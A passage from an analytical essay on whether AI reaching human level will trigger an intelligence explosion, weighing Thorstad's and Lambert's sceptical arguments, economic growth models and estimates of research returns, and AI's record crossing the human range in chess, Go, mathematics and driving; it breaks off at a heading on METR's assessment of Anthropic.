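If these sceptics are right, the prediction that AI will reach human level and soon become superintelligent is too vague to test. A forecaster would have to name the abilities involved and say whom the AI must beat. For example, a forecaster might predict that within ten years of matching the best AI researchers, AI systems will discover drugs that no company could have found with the tools of 2026. Fixing the date stops the standard from rising as companies adopt better AI.

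Kelly could consider this forecast without ranking minds. Deutsch could accept it too, because people might understand the drugs once they had them. Weyl might still object to treating the AI and the company as rivals. The forecast depends on how closely skill at drug discovery follows skill at AI research. That link is probably weaker than the one between mathematics and AI research, because drug trials take years.

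## The view that AI will pass human level without an explosion

Some people who expect AI to surpass humans do not expect an intelligence explosion. They think AI will overtake the best experts in one field after another while progress stays gradual, or speeds up for a time and then settles down. They accept that AI will help build better AI, but doubt that this help will grow faster than the work gets harder.

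The philosopher David Thorstad defends the sceptical part of this view in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that it will then improve ever faster until it is hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than we are. He points out that even exponential growth can be slow. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would still take 20 years.

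Twenty years would still be within the decades that Chalmers allows, so someone can agree with Thorstad that there will be no explosion and still accept Chalmers's conclusion. Thorstad disagrees more sharply with Good, and with anyone who expects superintelligence within months of human-level AI.

### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad first argues that sustained accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026 if the pattern continued. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This example is a good reason not to extend a curve without asking what drives it. But people who predict an explosion do name a cause, that AI would take over the research, so Thorstad also has to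 explain why that cause would be too weak.

Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved less than one. Between 1971 and 1991 rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end this took eighteen times as much research. Thorstad grants that AI would be better than people at keeping track of a large body of knowledge, but he doesn't think this would solve the problem, because the easy discoveries would already be gone.

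Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. He notes that if engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of an algorithm, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. He suggests that search methods and neural networks may already be close to the best possible, since people have worked on them for so long. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can suddenly build thousands of times faster.

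He seems right about factories, but the record of software since then counts against him. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. Methods near their limit could not have improved so much. There may be much less room for improvement now, though nobody knows how much is left.

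Thorstad also expects physical limits to slow growth. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms wide, chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits apply to how much computing fits on one chip. AI companies have so far got around them by buying more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year. This growth can't last forever, but it could continue until AI is well past human level.

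His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

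The chess result depends on the choice of scale, as Kelly's graphs of intelligence did. Researchers measure the strength of chess programs in Elo points, and Toby Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in the odds of winning. An explosion depends on how much a more capable AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, and nobody can work that out from a chess rating.

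### Turing and the emulated brain

Thorstad also criticises the example of Turing, which Chalmers used to support his proportionality thesis about intelligence and design ability. Turing worked at the very start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so his success is poor evidence about returns after many rounds of improvement. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so greater intelligence does not guarantee greater design ability. He also doubts that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, since Turing's achievements are a reason to think the gap was large.

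These criticisms seem right, and they leave Chalmers with little evidence for the thesis. They don't show that it is false.

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the argument of Bostrom, who models the pace of progress as design effort divided by the difficulty of improvement. Bostrom suggests that the first software copy of a human brain might be easy to improve, for example by simplifying the simulation so that it runs faster. Thorstad agrees that the first improvements could come quickly, but he sees no reason to expect them to continue until they produce superintelligence. Bostrom concedes that this kind of work might soon run into diminishing returns.

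### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reaches a similar conclusion from the way companies build language models. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 Interconnects essay, he says an explosion requires that models can keep improving themselves, that each improvement is bigger than the last, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency. He accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but he expects friction to waste more of the effort as companies add agents and computers. He therefore expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect.

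One source of friction is that AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, while the best researchers have to make many ideas work together at once. Improving that number may not make the model more useful to users. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at other things. He remembers the excitement about AutoML, a field that aimed to find network designs automatically, when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, but AutoML never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than it did, though not enough to replace the top researchers soon.

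Lambert also doubts that companies can make good use of huge numbers of agents. A researcher who gives work to three or four agents gains a lot. Some people can keep thirty or forty busy, but he thinks few could come up with 300 worthwhile tasks a day. He expects AIs that manage other AIs to soon have the same trouble, because similar models tend to propose similar solutions.

Finally, people decide how computing power is allocated. Most of the early gains from AI agents have come from small optimisations that use less than a million dollars' worth of computing a day. Lambert thinks companies are unlikely to let AI run multibillion-dollar experiments without human involvement.

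Much of this argument depends on AI remaining worse than the best people at research judgment. Lambert expects models to stop improving at it, as he thinks they mostly have at writing. Cunningham and colleagues cite some evidence against him from Anthropic, which compared decisions about AI research made by AI and by human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers 50% of the time, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But choosing the next step in one project is easier than deciding how a company should spend a year's computing budget, so this evidence doesn't settle the matter.

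Lambert also quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that a "complexity brake" makes further progress harder as science learns more about intelligence. Allen noted that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. The brake may apply to understanding intelligence, but developers have built capable models without understanding in detail how they work, so it may slow AI developers less than neuroscientists.

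### When diminishing returns prevent an explosion

Thorstad and Lambert give good reasons to expect AI to get harder to improve. That alone doesn't rule out an explosion, because better AI also adds to the research effort.

In Chalmers's sequence of machines, the machines improve without limit if each generation is 10% better than the last, but level off about 21% above the start if that gain halves each time. In an intermediate case, the gain is 10% divided by the number of the generation, so it falls from 10% to 5%, 3.3% and 2.5%. There is then no ceiling, but the machines take more than 600 generations to become twice as good.

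These examples leave out how long each generation takes. Economists include time by using a growth model. In a simple version, AI does all the research and the company's computing power stays fixed. Software that is twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. With the returns parameter *r* (doublings of software quality per doubling of all the research done so far), the model works like this:

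1. For software quality to double, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. So each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before.
3. After each doubling, there are twice as many AI researchers to do the work.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the last, which is 2^(1/*r* − 1).

Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so the first three take 12, 8.5 and 6 months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. If *r* is 0.5, the work needed for each doubling quadruples while the workforce only doubles, so the first three take 12, 24 and 48 months.

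| *r* | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17 | 25 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | 6 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 3 years 4 months |

When *r* is close to 1, the difference between accelerating and slowing progress takes a while to show. Three doublings take 43 months if *r* is 0.8 and 32 months if it is 1.2. The model also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. If they duplicate one another's work, the doubling times lengthen or shorten more gradually, but the dividing line is still at 1.

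In this model, the rise in research effort in Thorstad's figures for chips is not by itself evidence against an explosion. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled 21 or 22 times, while the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the last. If the research workforce had doubled every time the chips did, each doubling would have taken about 57% as long as the last (1.14 ÷ 2), which corresponds to an *r* of about 5. Progress did not speed up like this because people did much of the research, and better chips did not double the number of people. Waiting for new factories would also have slowed the cycle.

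*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that progress can accelerate even while each improvement takes more work, if enough additional contributors share their methods and results. Another reason the figures for drugs and crops are weak evidence is that a new drug doesn't help researchers discover the next one, so the figures describe research without the feedback that is supposed to cause an explosion.

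### How large is *r*?

Once AI does all the research, progress stays gradual only if *r* is below 1. The central estimates that Chan and colleagues used are all above 1, so taken at face value they support the prediction of an explosion.

These estimates are not strong evidence, however. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who produced them, conclude in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that such estimates rest on weak data and misspecified models. They find much of the probability above 1 but consider the question highly uncertain, and they recommend experiments to answer it.

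Nobody can observe the quality of AI software directly, so researchers usually estimate how much additional computing power should have improved AI systems and attribute the rest of the improvement to better software. This method goes wrong if the new software only works well on larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others that found pre-training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones.

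Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case. Let *T* be the computing power used for training and *A* the quality of the algorithms, and let capability be *T* multiplied by whichever of the two is smaller. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect unless *T* also rises. An estimate of *r* from years when *T* was growing quickly would then greatly exaggerate what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed amount of computing power.

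This would be a serious problem for anyone who expects an explosion from software alone. But Gundlach's finding has another possible explanation, which is more favorable to that view. Companies may have looked for algorithms that suit large computers because they knew they were going to buy them. Researchers with a fixed supply of computing power might look for other kinds of algorithms and find them.

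The value of *r* could also change. It might be 1.5 while AI researchers fix inefficiencies that people never had time to address, then fall to 0.7 when those run out. Thorstad and Lambert could therefore accept that *r* is above 1 today.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as time to think. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far one can replace the other, using a quantity called the elasticity of substitution (σ). If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power with enough careful thought, for instance by picking better experiments. If it is below 1, extra thinking soon stops helping.

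Suppose thinking and computing start out equally important in a laboratory, and AI multiplies the thinking by a hundred while computing power stays the same. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 2, effective research effort rises about thirtyfold. If σ is 0.5, it nearly doubles, and more thinking could never take it past double.

Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, the shortage of computers doesn't prevent an explosion, and whether one happens still depends on *r*. If σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if ideas become so much easier to find as software improves that a fixed group of human researchers would cause one without AI. They find this condition fairly implausible.

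To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became cheaper relative to staff between 2014 and 2024. In their main model σ is 2.58, which means that when the price of computing halves relative to wages, companies use about six times as much of it per employee. That result favours an explosion. But AI models also grew enormously over the period, so an experiment close to the size of the best models needed far more computing than before. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate of σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more thinking without more experiments would produce no progress.

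The data are too poor to decide between the two results. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they relied on a report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. As they acknowledge in a footnote, this implies that the number of large experiments never changed, which makes the estimate based on those experiments especially doubtful.

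The one-third figure may also be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development computing for final training runs and 90% for experiments. If the two figures describe the same thing, OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments as for training, not a third as much.

The bottleneck would ease if AI researchers got steadily better at using small experiments to predict the results of large ones. Companies can also buy more computers with the money that better AI brings in. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic feedback in their fullest model, but expect it to work more slowly than improvements in software. Local opposition can also get in the way, and protests led to the cancellation of at least twenty American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

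### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists who first published their paper in July 2026, asked whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. Against Good, they point out that even fully automated research could slow down if ideas became harder to find or one input ran short. They therefore look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in staff or computing power.

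In their model this happens if three quantities multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, which is in effect *r*
- how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve

They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate the effect of better algorithms at about 6.5. The product is above 1 if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than about 15%, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

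The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The authors think the staff very probably overestimated the gain, so the true figure may be lower still. They conclude that acceleration was not yet sustaining itself, though the feedback seemed to be getting stronger.

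This favours gradual progress, but only weakly, because small changes to the inputs reverse the conclusion. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the average gain of 9% a point exceeds. Averaging over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, it was about 19% a point. But OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore have grown faster than the paper assumes, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

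Two of the authors, writing for METR, call the calculation "very loose". They don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain how an acceleration could begin and then stop. Suppose half the computing used in training goes to a step that AI can improve and half to a step that it can't. Even if AI eliminates the computing needed for the first step, training becomes only twice as efficient. Some steps also have limited room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, no improvement can more than double its speed. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so they think such temporary accelerations are likely.

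An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could rapidly get better at mathematics, programming and optimising algorithms without improving nearly as fast at work that is harder to check. The authors consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all abilities. It would not produce superintelligence unless the narrow system discovered a way of learning that helped with everything else.

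### The time between generations

In the growth model, software quality becomes infinite at a fixed date when *r* is above 1. Ord traces this result to the assumption that AI improves continuously, when in reality it improves in steps that each take time. He shows that capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if infinitely many generations of AI are completed by then and their gains add up without limit.

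This is why the generation times have to shrink so quickly. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, like the cycles in Solomonoff's argument, even an AI that gained only one point per generation would reach infinity within two years. But if the generations take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there would never be a date by which infinitely many generations had passed, however large the gains.

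Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign the tools and instructions around a model in seconds, but better methods for the first stage of training take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements if the slower ones don't keep up.

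This supports the sceptics against models in which progress becomes infinite, including Solomonoff's and Bostrom's, but it gives them much less support against a very fast rise. If capability grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would never become infinite, but after a year it would be about 310 times its starting level.

Ord finds it quite plausible that AI progress will be exponential while people do the research, speed up as machines take over, and then become exponential again, at a much faster rate, once the time between generations of AI can't get any shorter. Eventually it would level off, perhaps at the limit of intelligence itself, or at a much lower ceiling, such as the limits of neural networks, silicon chips or the available data. If the ceiling were low enough, AI could go through an intelligence explosion and still fall short of superintelligence.

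He also warns that measurements over a limited period can't establish which path AI is on, because returns may later rise or fall. This applies to the estimates of *r* and to the 15% threshold, so companies would have to keep repeating such measurements. Ord suggests they also report how long each generation of AI takes them.

Even without an explosion, progress could be very fast. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, a superintelligence that would have taken people thirty years to build would take three, even though Thorstad would be right that there had been no sustained acceleration.

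## What happened when AI reached human level in particular fields

AI has surpassed people in some fields long before matching them in intellectual work as a whole. Its record in those fields is the best available test of whether machines quickly surpass human level once they reach it.

One reason to expect AI to pass through the human range quickly is that human brains are so alike. Grace (2015) sets out this argument in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* before criticizing it. If the slowest and smartest people have brains of almost the same design, then anyone who can build a mind like the slowest person's should need only a small change to build one like the smartest person's. AI would then move between those levels so quickly that nobody would have time to use it at any level in between.

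Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that the differences between people may not show how hard it is to design a better mind, because harmful mutations could explain much of them. She compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow car may just have a broken fuel tank, which takes only an afternoon to mend because somebody has already designed a fast car. An inventor whose home-made car can't yet match the slowest still has all the design work to do, so matching the slowest car wouldn't mean the inventor could soon overtake the fastest.

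Grace's reply removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but we need historical records to show whether the crossing will be slow. In *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, the blogger Scott Alexander says he found the argument for a fast crossing very convincing until he saw the history of computer chess and Go that Grace had compiled.

### Decades for board games

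Chess players have Elo ratings, which run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest any person has reached. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a program at about 800 in 1957, based on a graph whose source AI Impacts didn't find. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a program is the stronger player. AI Impacts estimates that programs overtook the best human players in 2006, when one called Rybka reached 2902. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558. If ratings for people and programs are comparable, the highest-rated human player in history could expect to score about two points in a hundred games against it.

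Chess programs took about 49 years to get from beginner to champion. They gained about 43 rating points a year in that time and about 47 a year over the next 14 years, so the pace hardly changed as they passed us. The 1957 rating is uncertain, but an error of 200 points would change the 43-point average by only about four points. The steady pace suggests that reaching champion level doesn't much affect the rate of progress. It isn't evidence against a feedback loop in AI research, though, because chess programs don't design chess programs.

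AI took more than thirty years to cross the range of human performance in Go, from beginner to top player. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that the first Go program dates from 1968 and that programs were probably better than human beginners by 1987. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017. AI Impacts has also estimated how long AI took to cross the human range in draughts and in classifying photographs from the ImageNet collection, and Korzekwa (2020) has done the same for the video game StarCraft.

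| Field | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to superhuman | about 49 years |
| Go | beginner to superhuman | over 30 years |
| English draughts | beginner to superhuman | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | beginner to superhuman | about 21 years |
| ImageNet photographs | untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

Yudkowsky offers AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample to Chollet. It surpassed human players after three days of playing against itself. After longer training, it won 89 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Ke Jie.

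AlphaGo Zero learned Go in three days, but it took researchers more than thirty years to find a system that could learn it that way. So to predict how soon AI will go from average to superhuman in a new field, we first need to know whether anyone has a method that works there. If someone does, the improvement might take days, but otherwise it might take as long as the research needed to find one.

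### FrontierMath in fourteen months

AI progressed much faster in mathematics than in chess. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the AI risk researcher Damon Binder (posting as djbinder, 2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked language models for being unable to multiply reliably. In the summer of 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students.

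The research group Epoch AI launched a harder test, FrontierMath, in November 2024. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes its history. More than sixty mathematicians helped write the first 300 problems, and the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, thought the hardest problems might remain beyond AI for several years.

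In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of fifty even harder problems. Most of the writers were professors or postdoctoral researchers. Each did a few weeks of research, then turned the result into a question whose answer a computer could check. Epoch said AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

The intermediate scores come from two Epoch AI publications: *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which tested three models by hand, and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

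| Model | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% |

Scores of 38% and below are not strictly comparable with scores of 83% and above. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected twelve of the problems and removed seven, so faults in the test may explain some of the early failures. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the 43 problems that remain, two of them public. Astra's score corresponds to solving 40 of the other 41.

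OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see many of its problems, which might have helped its models. But GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see (25% solved) than on those it couldn't (55%). Anthropic has no such access, and its Claude Fable 5 still scored 90.2%.

A model answers a Tier 4 problem by submitting a short program that returns the solution, often a whole number or a formula. It scores one point if the answer is right and nothing otherwise. It doesn't have to prove anything, which leaves room for shortcuts. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models would look for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

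Tier 4 covers only the top of the human range. An average person would score zero, and an expert may need weeks for one problem in their own specialty, so AI was already ahead of nearly everyone at 5%. In those fourteen months, it went from doing a little of what specialists can do to doing almost all of it. Its earlier progress from arithmetic to research took much longer.

### Problems that nobody had solved

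Tier 4 problems have answers known to the people who wrote them, but in 2026 AI began to settle famous questions that no one had answered. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Klainerman reports that this took up to 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models.

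Many less famous results also came out, including 372 that OpenAI released at once on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing, so most of them needed far fewer than 10,000 agents.

In December djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top hundred, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most resolved in any earlier year was four. According to his analysis, quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), 95 of the top 300 were resolved in 2026, seven by people working alone and 88 by AI systems or people working with them. The blog estimates that the last six months brought about 25 years' worth of progress at the old rate, which would be fifty times as fast.

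Counterexamples make up only a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The proportion in the October release was also about a fifth. A counterexample is a single case that refutes a general claim, and a machine might find one by searching for long enough. If AI had mostly found counterexamples, its results would be easy to explain away.

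AI often used methods that people already had. In a comment collected in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two October problems, which is to replace a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He called the solutions deeply creative and said the two problems could not be further apart. This is the skill at connecting ideas that Patel expects machines to bring to AI research.

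Some of the problems were obscure rather than hard. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, has criticised people for treating the whole list as a measure of AI progress. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, in some cases because someone found or confirmed a years-old solution.

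Adamczewski and Bloom set a stricter test in *FrontierMath Erdős*, using 68 of the hardest and most interesting problems still open in August 2026. They gave each of five models up to $300 and 72 hours per problem, with no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other models solved none. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, so a model could find a correct argument and still fail to write it out in time. Even so, Astra's 3% is far below 97.6%. Adamczewski and Bloom also describe as a watershed for research three earlier AI solutions to famous Erdős problems that had been the subject of many papers.

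The October release is further evidence of this. Tao had complained in a lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not", but this time we know that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all those it tried. AI can therefore be superhuman, in the sense of solving far more open problems in a year than all mathematicians together, while failing to solve most of the problems it tries.

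Klainerman thinks that proofs are the wrong thing to count. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then used the symmetries of an equation's solutions to explain why. His ideas transformed algebra, while mathematicians largely forgot Abel's proof. Klainerman argues that AI has not shown that it can do what Galois did. Jacob Tsimerman, another Fields medallist, predicted in July 2026 that within a few years AI would also become superhuman at suggesting conjectures and definitions. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible. His distinction is real, but the list of things AI can't do in mathematics has been shrinking very quickly.

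### Driving

Driving looks easier to automate than research in number theory, since most adults can drive and hardly any can do such research. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo, and by November 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have over the same distance.

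On 11 November California barred the same cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026).

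Waymo's cars can be safer than people on average and still make mistakes that hardly any licensed driver would make. Crash statistics mostly reflect ordinary traffic, where a machine that never gets tired or looks at its phone does very well. A line of patrol cars across a freeway is rare, but most people understand at once what it means. The safety comparison is presumably with all drivers, including drunk and sleepy ones, so it doesn't establish that Waymo's cars are as safe as the most careful humans.

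A ban is also a decision by officials, not a measurement of skill. If one teenager drives into a construction site, the state can suspend that teenager's licence and leave the others on the road. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them.

### Why some fields went faster

The usual explanation is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answers, as in Go or Lean proofs, because this makes reinforcement learning easy. Good driving is harder to score. Crashes are easy to identify but too rare to teach a system much, and scoring by crashes alone would favor a car that blocked the street by stopping whenever it was unsure.

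Checkable answers can't be the whole explanation, because anyone could check who had won a game of chess in 1957, and programs still needed half a century, much faster computers and better methods to beat the champion. Answers in programming are checkable too, yet Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, finds that Astra has the record score in mathematics but scores 164 for software on Epoch's scale, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

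Part of the pattern may come from what researchers choose to measure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a separate collection of unsolved questions, leans towards combinatorics and number theory because Epoch found the most automatically checkable problems there. If AI were improving just as fast at work that nobody can score, we would have fewer tests that could show it.

Learning from practice also helps. A system that only imitates people has no examples of anything better than the best people do, but by practising it can discover moves nobody has played. This requires failures that do little harm and use few resources, so it suits a Go program, which can lose a million games using only electricity, better than a car, which can't crash a million times.

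Waymo can let its software crash simulated cars, but a simulator contains only the situations that engineers have recorded or thought of. Klainerman points out that AlphaZero improved within a fixed framework that people had designed. Unlike the rules of Go, traffic rules can change partway through a drive, such as when a police officer directs traffic.

The physical world also limits how fast experience accumulates. At thirty miles an hour, one car would take about a thousand years to drive Waymo's 270 million miles non-stop. Waymo ran many cars at once, because no car can usefully practise at a hundred times normal speed. If an unusual situation comes up once in ten million miles, the whole record contains about 27 examples of it.

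Klainerman goes further, arguing that human thought depends on having a body that feels hunger, pain and fear, and that cameras and mechanical limbs can't supply this. The crash figures are evidence that driving in general doesn't require such a body, since driverless cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. The incident with the patrol cars fits his view better, although training on more examples of police roadblocks might fix the problem.

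If easy practice and fast checking matter as much as they seem to, AI's progress in surgery will probably resemble its progress in driving, while its progress in computer chip design, where engineers can test a layout in simulation, will probably resemble its progress in mathematics. With more computing power, AI should move through the range of human ability faster in both fields than it did in chess, but checking the results of surgery will still depend on how quickly patients heal.

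### Human level as a trigger and as a ceiling

Chess programs passed the best human player in 2006. No intelligence explosion followed, and there was no reason to expect one, because those programs could only play chess. Mathematics is a more serious test, since the models that prove theorems can also write software. Yet most of the world carried on as before. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) said he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could eventually find some.

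When AI surpasses people in one field, little may change outside it, unless that field is AI research. AI surpassed people at chess years before it could hold a conversation, and self-driving cars still drive into roadworks. This uneven progress doesn't fit Vinge's expectation that machines would equal us first and surpass us shortly afterwards. Anyone who predicts how soon superintelligence will follow human-level AI therefore has to specify which abilities must reach human level.

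The same record gives much more support to Chalmers, who thought it would be quite a coincidence if intelligence had its upper limit at about the human level. Human ability did not set the upper limit in chess, Go or mathematics. Chess programs kept improving for at least fourteen years after passing the best human player, Go programs kept improving too, and AI solved mathematical problems that everyone who tried them had failed to solve.

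However, a list of fields in which AI has crossed the human range leaves out any field where it got stuck partway, so the list can't show that no such field exists. Tests with a maximum score have a related weakness, because a model with a perfect score on Tier 4 might be slightly better than the best specialists or far better. The Erdős problems that Astra failed to solve are a better place to look for a limit on AI's ability, since people have failed to solve most of them for decades.

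## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI research is the one field where AI reaching human level could speed up progress in all the others. The direct evidence on whether AI is already speeding up this research is recent and comes mostly from inside one company, Anthropic.

People discussing this evidence often confuse three claims: that AI helps with research, that research has become faster, and that the speed-up is growing. Suppose a laboratory's models used to gain ten points a year on some index. If AI now writes most of the laboratory's code but the models still gain ten points a year, AI is helping without making research faster. If the models now gain twenty points every year, research is twice as fast, but the speed-up isn't growing. In an intelligence explosion, the yearly gains would look more like twenty points, then forty, then eighty.

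### METR's assessment of Anthropic

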